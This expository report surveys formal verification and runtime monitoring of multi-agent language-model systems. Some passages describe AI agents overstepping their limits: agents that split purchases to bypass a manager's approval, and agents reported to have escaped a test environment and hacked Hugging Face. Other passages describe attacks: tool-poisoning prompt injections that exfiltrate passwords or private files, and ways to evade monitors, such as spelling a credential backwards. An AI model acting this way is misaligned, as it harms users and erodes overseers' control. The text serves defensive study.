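An agent chooses a tool by reading its description. In Schlapbach's calculus, the description is a string that no transition rule examines, so an accurate description and a false one lead to the same steps. One of the proposed design rules requires descriptions to be informative. The score is the number of named entities, examples and constraints in a description divided by the description's length, so a false description can score as well as a true one.

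A malicious server may also hide instructions in a tool's description, such as an instruction to send the user's passwords to the server. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in text it was supposed to use only as information.

Schlapbach argues that types prevent the attack. If descriptions have the type "string" and only values of the type "code" can run, the agent may only display a description, and a program that tries to run one fails the type check.

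The theorem shows that the surrounding program will not execute a tool's description as code, but tool poisoning can still influence what the agent does. To use a tool, the agent has to pass the description to its language model, which may then follow it by making an ordinary, correctly typed tool call. Schlapbach leaves a fuller model of prompt injection to future work.

Another result in the paper is more robust because it does not depend on what the model reads. If a tool keeps an access key as a private name and the types forbid sending it, no outside process can obtain the key. In the purchasing system, `reg` and `pay` are protected for the same reason.

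### Why another company's agent would follow the protocol

Projected programs are of little use if the agents do not run them. A supplier's agent has its own aims and may leave a protocol that does not serve them. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) extends choreographies to describe these aims.

Their example is a bookseller who quotes a price to a buyer. An ordinary choreography fixes how each side decides, for instance that the buyer accepts any price within budget. Pact adds three kinds of statement:

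```
price = seller.choose(float)          the seller is free to choose the price
buyer.values(book.quality)            the buyer cares about the book's quality
book.quality <- world.choose(float)   neither side controls the quality
```

With these additions, the protocol describes a game in the sense of game theory. Each agent can supply its own beliefs about the others and check whether taking part is worthwhile. The agents have to reveal that they value something, but not how much.

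Gopinathan and colleagues built a program that computes a strategy by having each side simulate the other to a limited depth. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of high quality. A seller who expects this charges a high price for every book. A buyer who reasons further learns to trust the price less. This pattern is familiar from economist George Akerlof's work on the market for used cars.

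This analysis tells us things that deadlock-freedom cannot, but it has no proofs behind it yet. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet given Pact a formal semantics or proved that the translation into games is correct. A computed strategy also depends on the beliefs that someone enters, and a real language-model agent may not follow that strategy.

### Agents with limited resources

*µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) defines a calculus for agents on devices with little memory, bandwidth and power. The calculus does not depend on how an agent makes decisions, so a language-model agent could use it. However, the experiments involve only simulated agents and message handling on ordinary hardware.

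In µACP, agents exchange four kinds of message: PING, TELL, ASK and OBSERVE. Mallick and Chebolu prove that these are enough to reproduce conversations in FIPA-ACL, an agent communication standard from the 1990s, if each conversation has finitely many states and conversations nest only to a fixed depth. For example, a request becomes an ASK followed by a TELL that reports completion. The proof shows that every conversation in the original protocol has a counterpart in µACP, but the µACP version might also allow conversations that the original rules out. A safety property of the original therefore needs a new proof for the µACP version.

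Each message also uses part of an agent's budget, and an agent can act only if enough is left. It follows by induction that no agent ever exceeds its budget. Mallick and Chebolu checked this proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. They also used Coq to check that agents voting on a value never settle on two different values, even if some of the agents crash.

Separately, they described the system in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps, and searched the model with TLC, the TLA+ model checker. They found no violation in searches covering three to seven agents and one to ten million states. The number of states grew by a factor of about 1.8 with each extra agent. At that rate, a model with 20 agents would have about 6.6 billion states.

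The proofs cover agents that crash and messages that get lost, but not agents that send false messages, such as an approver that has learned to report approvals it never gave. Mallick and Chebolu simulated 30 agents, five of which could misbehave arbitrarily, and the group still reached agreement, but they present this as a demonstration and exclude such faults from the proofs. The Coq proofs cover every run of the model, while the simulations, the largest of which had up to 10,000 agents, are evidence only about the runs that took place.

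### Requirements for a host agent

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model a host agent, which takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents or tools. A second model describes the life of one sub-task, from "created" through states such as "ready", "dispatching" and "in progress" to "completed", "error" or "canceled". They state 17 properties for the host agent and 14 for sub-tasks in temporal logic. Two of them are:

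```
AG( request → AF response )              every request eventually gets a response
AG( invoke(agent) → validated(agent) )   the host calls only validated agents
```

AG means "always, in every run", and AF means "eventually, in every run". The contribution is the two models and the list of properties, not a proof that any existing system has them.

Some of the properties depend on strong assumptions. The rule about validated agents assumes that the validation module works correctly. It also requires only that an agent has passed validation, so an agent that has changed since then still counts as validated. Three other properties state that calls to other agents and tools eventually return. The host cannot ensure this by itself, and the property that every request gets a response depends on it.

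Two properties in the list also conflict. One allows a sub-task to enter "dispatching" only from "ready". The other requires a sub-task waiting for a retry to go straight to "dispatching" if the retry policy permits. Both can hold only if the policy never permits a retry. The conflict is easy to fix, but it shows why it helps to run even a plausible list of requirements through a model checker.

### From specifications to running software

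A protocol model can be correct when the software that implements the protocol is flawed, and vice versa. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in both. They studied five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

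They split each specification into clauses and recorded whether each one used "must", "should" or "may". They then generated TLA+ models from the clauses, with separate steps for the protocol, its environment and an attacker. When TLC found a violation, they tried to reproduce it in the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers use to build on the protocol.

The models are small. TLC examined runs of at most 12 operations, and the MCP model had three sessions, three tools and eight messages. Checks this small can find a short attack, but a property that passes them could still fail in a longer run.

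Of the 55 combinations of eleven security checks and five protocols, ten did not apply, ten passed and 35 failed. Zheng and colleagues count 12 of the 35 failures as confirmed in software and 23 as failures of the specification alone. Their summary of the software tests lists more confirmed failures for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol than this count includes, so 12 may be too low.

A failed check does not always mean that someone broke a rule:

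| Finding | Specification | Software |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool results can carry hidden instructions | Servers must clean their output | Five test attacks passed through the SDK unchanged |
| MCP credentials remain valid after a session closes | Recommends limits on their lifetime | Confirmed in the SDK |
| A2A agents can pass on authority beyond the original grant | Has no rule | Confirmed in the SDK |

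Only the first of these findings is a violation of a requirement in the specification. Zheng and colleagues also tested three official MCP servers, for web pages, databases and code repositories, and none of the injected texts they tried was blocked.

In one case, the model of MCP allowed a request that it should have refused, but in practice the web layer underneath the protocol blocked it. Some of the 80 software tests ran an attack, while others only inspected the source code and found that a protection was missing.

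The finding about delegation depends on how strictly one defines authority. In Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, the rule for any two different agents A and B is:

```
delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]
```

An agent may delegate only what it held at the start. A requester that receives an approval k and passes it to a colleague would break this rule, but in the pi-calculus sending k is an ordinary message. The company can't call this a flaw until it decides whether approvals should be transferable.

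### Failures caused by combining protocols

Two services can each follow their own protocol and still be unsafe together. Zheng and colleagues take an example from the security company Snyk. An agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files. After reading a page that contains a hidden instruction, the agent uses the file-conversion server to open a private file and the web-fetching server to send its contents to the attacker. Every message is valid, and neither server has malfunctioned.

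Zheng and Zhang call the missing property composition safety, which means that each protocol's security properties should still hold when a shared program connects the protocols. Zheng and colleagues tested eight pairings, each made up of two different protocols or two copies of the same one. For each pairing, they listed security obligations and used the TLC model checker to search for violations.

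| Combination | Obligations | Violated | Tests on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | none |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 5, of which 1 ran an attack |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | none |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | none |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | none |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | none |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | none |
| Total | 43 | 30 | 9 |

In the combination of MCP and A2A, a hidden instruction in a tool's output reaches a program that coordinates several agents, and the program then delegates more authority than the user granted. In the two combinations with ANP, ANP's strong checks on who sent a message do not help, because a correctly identified agent can still pass on harmful text.

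The 30 out of 43 figure is not a failure rate for deployed systems, because Zheng and colleagues chose the obligations themselves and the models include an attacker. Six of the eight combinations have no supporting software tests. The study did not examine combinations of three or more protocols.

These failures are consistent with the rules for compositional proofs, because the contracts those rules need are missing. No protocol contains a clause such as "text from a web page must not lead to reading a private file", and Zheng and colleagues found that no specification makes anyone responsible for enforcing one. Allegrini and colleagues describe a related gap, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool gives a harmless-sounding task to an agent that has access.

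The proof about approved payments suggests how to deal with both cases, because it already covers requesters that do anything their channels allow, and a hidden instruction gives them no new abilities. If an agent has one channel for reading private files and another for sending data to the web, the proof has to cover the possibility that it may use them together to leak the files. The company can prevent this leak by giving the two channels to different agents, provided the agent with the files cannot pass their contents to the agent with web access.

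## Monitoring agents and repeating proofs after deployment

The proof about approved payments assumes that the approver keeps its contract. If the company wrote the approver, it can check this before release. If another firm hosts the approver, or the approver edits its own code, the company may have nothing to check until the approver is running. It can then use a runtime monitor, a program that reads the approver's messages as they pass and reports or blocks those that break a rule. The company can also repeat its proofs and tests whenever an agent changes.

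### A monitor for the approver

Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, derive monitors automatically from session types. Their theory covers two parties, at least one of which is a black box. Messages carry data and not channels, so an approval here is a code that the requester quotes later. From the approver's side, the conversation has this type:

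```
S = rec X. ?Ask(Order). ⊕{ !Approve(Code, Order). X ,
                           !Refuse(Text). X }
```

The sign `?` marks a message that the approver receives and `!` one that it sends. The sign ⊕ marks a choice that the approver makes, and `rec X` starts a loop. The translation works through the type piece by piece and produces a proxy, a program that stands between the two parties and forwards their messages:

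```
repeat:
  take a message from outside
      Ask(o), where o is an order:                       pass it to the approver
      anything else:                                     outside party at fault
  take a message from the approver
      Approve(k,p), where k is a code and p an order:    pass it on
      Refuse(t), where t is a text:                      pass it on
      anything else:                                     approver at fault
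```

This monitor checks less than the approver's contract requires, because the automatic translation generates only checks of labels and data types. If the approver receives a request for pens and answers `Approve(k, laptops)`, the message passes because `laptops` has the right data type. The developer has to add a test that the two orders match (p = o), which the monitor language supports, and a list of used codes so that no code is used twice. The list grows with every purchase, but the company can avoid keeping one by letting the proxy create the codes, so that the approver answers only yes or no.

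The contract's other clause forbids the approver from revealing `reg` or `pay`. On a network these would be credentials, and a proxy could search each outgoing text for them. The approver could evade that search by spelling a credential backwards in the reason for a refusal. It is safer for the proxy to make the registrations itself and never give the approver the credentials.

A monitor can also observe messages without relaying them. The payment service reports each message to the monitor after receiving it, so monitoring doesn't delay messages, and purchases continue if the monitor crashes. However, the service already has a bad message by the time the monitor reads it. A proxy delays every message and stops all traffic if it fails. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues chose the proxy because it shields the receiver, and they measured limited overheads in their benchmarks. The company would probably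 also choose a proxy, because payments are hard to reverse.

### Which violations a monitor can detect

A monitor has only ever seen finitely many messages, and this limits what it can report. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave a definition of monitorability in 2006. With α and γ standing for finite runs and β for an infinite continuation, it says:

```
α settles P:        αβ ∈ P for every β,  or  αβ ∉ P for every β
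P is monitorable:   for every α there is a γ such that αγ settles P
```

Every safety property is monitorable. Take any finite run. If all its continuations have the property, the run has settled the matter. If some continuation lacks it, then by the definition of safety a violation occurs after finitely many steps, and the run up to that point settles it. Most liveness properties are out of reach:

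| Requirement | Can a monitor see it fail? | Can a monitor see it succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| No order gets paid without approval | yes | no |
| This request eventually gets an answer | no | yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | no | no |
| Every request gets an answer within an hour | yes | no |

The requirement in the third row is not monitorable, since another request can always arrive. Adding a deadline, as in the last row, turns it into a safety property that a monitor with a clock can check. But the new requirement is stricter, and an approver that is working correctly may violate it when its queue is long.

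Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that their derived monitors never flag an agent whose code fits the session type. They also prove that no monitor of a black box can both guarantee this and flag every agent whose code does not fit. One reason is that a monitor cannot detect a fault in code that has not run. For example, an approver may send an illegal message only for orders above a million euros, and no such order may ever arrive. Another reason is that an approver that never answers violates its type, but neither a monitor nor a message log can distinguish it from a slow one. A year without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that an approver whose behaviour changed last night still fits its type.

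### When blocking a message stops the system

The monitors of Bartolo Burlò and colleagues halt as soon as they find a violation, which cuts off both parties. A single malformed answer therefore stops purchasing for everyone if all the requesters share one approver and one monitor, but stops only the affected purchase if each purchase has its own monitor.

Discarding the bad message and continuing can also cause a deadlock. In the purchasing workflow of Bollig and colleagues, the requester and the payment service both wait for the approver's yes or no. If a monitor discards the approver's answer, both wait forever. The workflow's proof of deadlock freedom assumed that channels deliver every message, and the monitor breaks this assumption.

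The monitor can instead replace the bad message with a legal one. For the approver, `Refuse` is always available and causes no payment. Not every protocol has such a message. If the bank must send the requester a receipt and sends something malformed, the only legal replacement is a receipt, which the monitor cannot truthfully write. A designer who plans for monitoring should therefore include an error branch at every point where a monitor might intervene.

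Another option is to return the message to its sender with an explanation. This suits language-model agents because they can often correct a mistake when told about it. It needs a limit on attempts, since an agent that keeps making the same mistake would otherwise hold up the purchase, just as a discarded message would.

### Monitors that each see part of the system

In a decentralised population, no single monitor sees all the messages. Suppose two approvers with separate monitors share a monthly budget of €10,000, and each approves a €6,000 order at about the same time. Each monitor registers only €6,000, which is within the limit, but the total is €12,000. The monitors could consult each other before releasing an approval, but this requires extra messages and creates a new way for the system to get stuck. Alternatively, the company could give each approver €5,000, which keeps the total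 within the limit but blocks both orders, even though the shared budget could cover one.

When monitors use separate clocks, their records may not show which of two events happened first. For example, a rule may forbid anyone from approving an order after the finance agent has declared a spending freeze. One monitor records the freeze at ten o'clock, and another records an approval with a timestamp five milliseconds later. If their clocks can differ by ten milliseconds, the approval may have come before the freeze, so nobody can tell from the two records whether it broke the rule.

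Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern introduced independently in 1988, replace the time of day with counters. Every agent keeps one counter for each agent in the system and attaches them all to each message. A monitor can use the counters to work out whether one event could have influenced another. If neither could have influenced the other, both orders are consistent with the observations, and the monitor can report only a possible violation. The number of possible orders grows quickly, and two agents that each perform ten actions without exchanging messages already allow 184,756. The counters also add a lot of data to messages, since each message in a system of 10,000 agents carries 10,000 counters.

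Rewording the rule is often easier. "No approver approves an order after it has received the freeze notice" concerns events at one agent, so that agent's monitor can check it alone. The new rule is weaker because an approver may miss the notice, as in the freeze protocol. The company could also require approvers to have received confirmation within the last minute that no freeze is in force. This limits the harm to about a minute of approvals, but purchasing stops whenever the confirmations stop arriving.

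### Tests with language-model agents

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a proxy between pairs of language-model agents that negotiated over A2A. The proxy sent a message back to its sender if it broke a firm rule. Messages that were legal but suspicious, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last, were forwarded with a note. Bargaining had four rules, including that turn numbers rise by one and that nobody changes the deadline.

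In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as highly as the other, and their preferences were opposite. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. There were 30 trials per condition with each of two small models. The results below give the share of the maximum value that successful negotiations reached, with the standard deviation in brackets:

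| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% (10) | 76% (9) |
| Fixed message format, no proxy | 76% (15) | 84% (7) |
| Fixed message format with proxy | 78% (8) | 83% (6) |

With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement, with or without the proxy. The proxy hardly changed the averages, but Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that it made outcomes more consistent for both models. The difference is clear for the smaller model, but for the larger one the standard deviation fell from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points over 30 trials, which could easily be chance. The results tables do not show how many violations the proxy caught or missed, or how much delay it added.

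Such a proxy cannot detect whether an agent bids truthfully. In an auction experiment, the rules made it best for each agent to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although the right agent always won. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent may change its bidding without any visible change in the protocol, and they recommend runtime checks against this. But their proxy checks bids against the auction's rules, and an untruthful bid breaks none of them. To detect the change, a company would have to retest the agent with items whose value the company knows.

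AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, is a rule language with more complete measurements. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. Hand-written rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and the checks took milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for simulated household robots missed 29% of the hazards, though about 96% of their alarms were correct. The gaps came from the rules themselves, so a faster or more reliable monitor would not have closed them.

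### Re-estimating a model from live data

Some requirements concern how often something happens, so no single message can violate them. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (2012), Radu Calinescu, Carlo Ghezzi, Marta Kwiatkowska and Raffaela Mirandola proposed repeating probabilistic model checking while a system runs. A program counts events, uses the counts to update the probabilities in a model of the system, and checks the requirements against the updated model. If a requirement fails, the system changes its configuration.

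Suppose the requirement is that at most one request in 1,000 goes unanswered. A call to the approver's language model fails with probability q, and the requester tries up to three times. If failures are independent, a request goes unanswered with probability q³, so the requirement holds as long as q is at most 10%. Antonio Filieri, Carlo Ghezzi and Giordano Tamburrelli showed in 2011 how to derive such formulas before deployment, so that repeating the check only means putting in new numbers, which takes almost no time.

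The estimate of q is the harder part. Suppose the approver's provider installs a new model, and failures become more frequent:

| Calls used for the estimate | Failures | Estimate of q | Unanswered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 before the change | 400 | 8.0% | 0.05% |
| 500 after the change | 75 | 15.0% | 0.34% |
| All 5,500 together | 475 | 8.6% | 0.06% |

Someone who pools all the data would conclude that the requirement still holds. The latest 500 calls alone reveal the problem, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The latest 50 would reveal it sooner, but with a margin of ten points, too wide to tell 15% from 10%. At 100 calls an hour, collecting 500 takes five hours, during which the company relies on an outdated estimate. The same delay applies to the limits on drifting rates in a population model.

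The formula can also become wrong. Three calls to the same model with the same question will often fail together, and q³ then underestimates how often all three fail, even if the company knows q accurately. The company should therefore also count unanswered requests directly.

### Redoing part of a proof

When a change affects only part of a system, most of an earlier proof may survive. Suppose the company lets unused approvals expire, so that requesters who vanish no longer leave the payment service listening forever:

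```
S = !reg(k,o).( k().p̅a̅y̅⟨o⟩ + τ.0 )
```

The proof about approved payments rested on an equation between counts, which each of four kinds of step preserved. Expiry is a fifth. It lowers `waiting(o)` by 1 and raises nothing, so the old equation fails. Adding a count of expired approvals repairs it:

```
approved(o) = registering(o) + waiting(o) + due(o) + paid(o) + expired(o)
```

The new step lowers `waiting(o)` and raises `expired(o)`, so it preserves the equation. The other four steps do not change `expired(o)`, so their checks still hold. The argument that outsiders never learn `reg` or `pay` also holds, because the new branch sends no message. Since `expired(o)` cannot be negative, `paid(o) ≤ approved(o)` still follows.

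This works because the change to the text is small and it is clear which parts of the proof depend on it. Training a language model, however, may change every weight slightly, and nobody knows which behaviours depend on which weights. After such a change, the company either relies on a proof that doesn't depend on the weights or tests the new model from the beginning.

### The cost of checking every change

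Suppose the company has 10,000 agents, each agent changes once a day, and a check takes 60 seconds on one machine. Checking each agent against its own contract then takes 600,000 seconds of computing a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so seven machines are enough. Without contracts, the company might have to check how the agents behave together:

| Subject of each check | Checks a day | Machines |
|---|---|---|
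| One agent and its contract | 10,000 | 7 |
| Two agents | 49,995,000 | 34,700 |
| Three agents | 167 billion | 116 million |

The figure for pairs applies if the company waits until the end of the day and checks each pair once. If it rechecks an agent with its 9,999 possible partners immediately after every change, it checks each pair twice and needs about 69,400 machines. In practice most agents never meet, so there are fewer pairs to check, but the company has to know which agents can contact which others.

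Seven machines would be busy more than 99% of the time. If changes arrive at random, the average wait for a check to begin is about nine minutes. An eighth machine cuts the wait to roughly 20 seconds. Agents that run on the same language model may change together. When the provider updates that model, 10,000 checks become due at once, and seven machines need almost 24 hours to finish them.

How often an agent changes depends on what counts as a change. If an agent updates its memory after each of 100 conversations a day, and each update needs a check, the company needs 694 machines even with contracts. The company can avoid most of these checks if the contract holds whatever the memory contains, as it does when ordinary code enforces the contract.

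### Between a change and its check

An agent that has changed but not yet passed its check runs on an outdated guarantee. If a company has 10,000 agents that each change once a day at a random time, and it checks them all at midnight, an average of 5,000 have outdated guarantees at any moment. If it instead requests a check as soon as an agent changes, and each agent waits 20 seconds for a check that takes 60 seconds, the average falls to about nine.

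It can fall to zero if the old version keeps working until the new one passes. This delays each change by 80 seconds, which would rarely matter for purchasing agents. But keeping the old version may be riskier. If the bank has just begun to reject payments above a limit and the update teaches agents about that limit, more orders get stuck every hour the update is delayed. The company might release urgent updates before they pass, with a stricter monitor, such as one that holds large payments for a person to approve.

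The company cannot always check a change before it takes effect. An agent's memory changes as it works, and if every new note had to pass a check first, the agent could not remember its current conversation. The company also cannot postpone changes it does not control, such as a provider replacing a hosted model. Some providers let customers stay on a dated version for a time, but otherwise the company may learn of the change only from its monitors.

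In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a safety proof. Checking a proof is mechanical and usually much quicker than finding one. The company could require the same of an agent that rewrites its own tools, and install a new tool only if its proof passed. It would lose some harmless tools whose proofs the agent couldn't find. Until recently this was impractical because writing proofs took so much expert work.

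### Proofs written by Claude

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can try only some inputs. The team turned the expected result of each test into a theorem about all inputs up to a given size, and Claude wrote the proofs.

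Claude's theorems cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to RISC-V machine code and rely on a model of Linux. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed bugs it found.

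*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody could read that much, or needs to, because the core of Rocq checked every step. It therefore makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proofs. People still have to read the theorem statements and the models of the processor and operating system.

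Theorem's earlier project, *lf-lean*, gives an idea of the time AI models can save. Theorem reports translating all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. AI models completed 97% of the statements unaided. People solved six very hard ones in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed two years and nine months to do the whole task, roughly 300 times as long as they actually spent. The comparison leaves out computing costs and the work of building the tools, and translating a textbook may be easier than verifying new software.

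Proofs that take little effort matter most to the purchasing company in the trusted part of its system, which consists of ordinary programs: the approver's surrounding code, the payment service and the monitor. If a language model can prove these programs correct, the company can verify the actual code as well as the pi-calculus term, and repeat the proof after every edit. A few weeks for 239 entry points is encouraging, but that figure doesn't measure how long it takes to redo one proof after a small change.

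Developers have begun to apply the method to software for agents. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the company's Agent SDK, a library for building agents. This led to 16 sets of corrections, some for race conditions, where the result depends on the timing of concurrent steps. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the bugs found but argue that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model.

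Errors can also occur in parts of a system that a proof does not cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

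The 123 libraries differ from a population of agents in ways that limit what can be concluded from the project. Each proof treats its program as single-threaded, so it doesn't cover the order of messages between concurrent parts, which is the main subject of process calculi. The code also doesn't change after Claude writes the proof. And the property was easy to state because each test already defined failure, whereas no such test defines a good purchasing decision. Claude could prove that the approver's code registers an order only after the language model approves it, but not that the approval was justified.

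## Harmful behaviour that breaks no protocol rule

Suppose the company's approver passes orders of up to $10,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a manager. An agent that has to buy 20 laptops for $30,000 learns to split the purchase into four orders of five laptops, each totalling $7,500. The approver passes all four, the bank pays, and the manager never sees the purchase. The agent may have learned only that small orders are approved sooner, without trying to deceive anyone.

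Every property proved so far still holds. The bank paid for each order once, after that order was approved. No agent obtained `reg` or `pay`, and every message had the right type. Even the new rule holds, since no order above $10,000 went through without the manager, although the company wanted to limit purchases rather than individual orders.

### Repairing the spending limit

The obvious repair is a cumulative limit. Let spent(r) be the total that the approver has passed automatically for agent r in the last 30 days. The approver then applies this test:

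```
pass o automatically only if   spent(r) + price(o) ≤ 10,000
```

This is a safety property with a simple invariant, that spent(r) never exceeds $10,000. But the approver now has to identify which agent sent each request. In the pi-calculus term, a request contains only an order and a reply channel, and the requester makes a new reply channel each time. The company therefore has to give each agent its own request channel or a key for signing requests. It also has to control who can start new agents. Under `!join(o).R`, every order starts a new requester with nothing spent, so any number of orders of up to $10,000 each would stay within the limit.

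The repair also restricts harmless behaviour. An agent that buys stationery for $300 at a time needs the manager's approval from its 34th purchase in a month. An agent can still buy the laptops without approval by placing one order every 30 days.

Suppose four agents share the purchase, and each orders five laptops. Each spends $7,500, so none reaches the limit. The company could set a limit per supplier, but the agents could use four suppliers, and a busy supplier would reach the limit through ordinary trade. The company wants a limit per purchase, but whether orders belong to the same purchase depends on what they are for. It could add a field for the purpose, but the agents fill it in and could each enter a different one.

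| Limit on automatic approvals | Information it requires | How agents can still split the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Per order | The price | Place several orders |
| Per agent | Who sent each request, and when | Share the purchase with other agents |
| Per supplier | Which suppliers belong together | Buy from several suppliers |
| Per purchase | What each order is for | State different purposes |

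Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty. US law forbids splitting cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, but the offence depends on the depositor's purpose, which a court has to infer from evidence outside the transactions.

A cap on total automatic approvals, say $200,000 a month, needs no information about identity or purpose. It holds however many agents there are and however they split the spending. With only the per-agent limit, 10,000 agents could spend $100 million a month. The cap doesn't stop the agents from buying the laptops, but it limits what the company can lose while someone works out a better rule.

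### Missing properties, meanings and channels

Order splitting involves a missing property, because nobody wrote down the rule the company wanted and so nobody proved that the system follows it. Once someone notices the loophole, the company can often write a better rule, provided it can collect the information that rule requires.

A protocol is harder to repair when the harm depends on what a message means. Suppose an agent places an order and gives the reason as "replacements for broken laptops". The message format only requires the reason to be text, so the order is valid even though no laptop is broken. A proof about messages cannot establish that their contents are true. The company has to check the reason against other evidence, such as an inventory that the agent cannot edit, and the guarantee then depends on the inventory being accurate.

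A missing channel is a way to communicate or act that the model omits. The four agents might coordinate through a shared folder where one of them has noted that small orders pass. They might also email an employee who pays the supplier by hand, or find a payment form on the open web.

Among these missing channels, the employee and the payment form damage the proof about approved payments, because they let money leave without passing through `pay`. The shared folder doesn't affect that proof, which already allows the requesters to do anything together. But the folder does matter for proofs that rely on how requesters behave. For example, the bound on how far a bad habit can spread assumed that requesters pick it up only by reading each other's orders.

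Agents have found such channels in practice. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Union may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. A model of such a test would normally contain the agents, their tasks and the scoring program. A proof about that model could be correct and still omit a route to another company's servers. Ruling out the break-in would have required a proof that the environment was isolated, using a model that included every real way out.

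*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The list covers only known cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, but it shows that companies cannot treat it as hypothetical.

### How teams of agents fail

The largest body of evidence on ordinary failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Their classification, MAST, groups these kinds into three categories: flaws in system design (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.4%) and poor checking of results (23.5%). Expert annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's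 kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

These categories do not separate what a protocol proof can exclude from what it cannot, so the table below regroups the 14 kinds. The grouping is a matter of judgement and assumes that the developers chose a suitable protocol and enforced it.

| Effect of a protocol proof | Kinds of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes the failure | Restarting the conversation; acting outside an assigned role | 3.7% |
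| Limits the failure without curing it | Repeating steps; not recognising when to stop; stopping too early; skipping or shortening checks | 42.5% |
| Has no effect | Ignoring the task's requirements; acting against one's own reasoning; checking wrongly; drifting off the task; not asking for clarification; forgetting, withholding or ignoring information | 53.9% |

A protocol can only partly address the middle group. It can end a loop after ten rounds, which saves money but leaves the task undone. It can require a message from a checking agent before the team finishes, but it can't ensure that the agent checks carefully. So even on a generous view, a protocol proof would have helped with fewer than half of these failures and prevented very few.

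The shares are percentages of failures, not of runs. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well repeat themselves less. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to teams that learn their own way of collaborating. Such a team can settle on a different topology each time because of chance and differences in training data, so the study reports three separate runs per setting. A protocol model written for one trained team might not describe the next.

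*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different parties and keep private information, such as a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent. Some of the failures it describes have no counterpart in MAST, such as a useful capability that no other agent discovers. Others, such as a task's scope changing when one agent passes it to another, become worse when the agents work for different parties. Repeated steps and restarted conversations, as MAST defines them, do not arise when each agent has its own context. A protocol helps with both of these failures, so protocol proofs may rule out even less of what goes wrong between companies.

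### Agents that become less safe with experience

An agent can also start out well and get worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this misevolution and tests whether an agent's own memory can cause it. In one experiment, a coding agent accumulated strategies from earlier work, and the researchers measured how often it refused to write harmful code with and without these strategies. They report that safety declined as experience accumulated.

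In another experiment, agents received records of past successes and failures, and a language model and a person judged their responses. No model gave an unsafe response without these records, but with them some agents began to do whatever had succeeded before, at the expense of what the user needed. An approver could similarly learn to approve requests it should refuse if requesters rated its answers, since approvals would earn better ratings than refusals.

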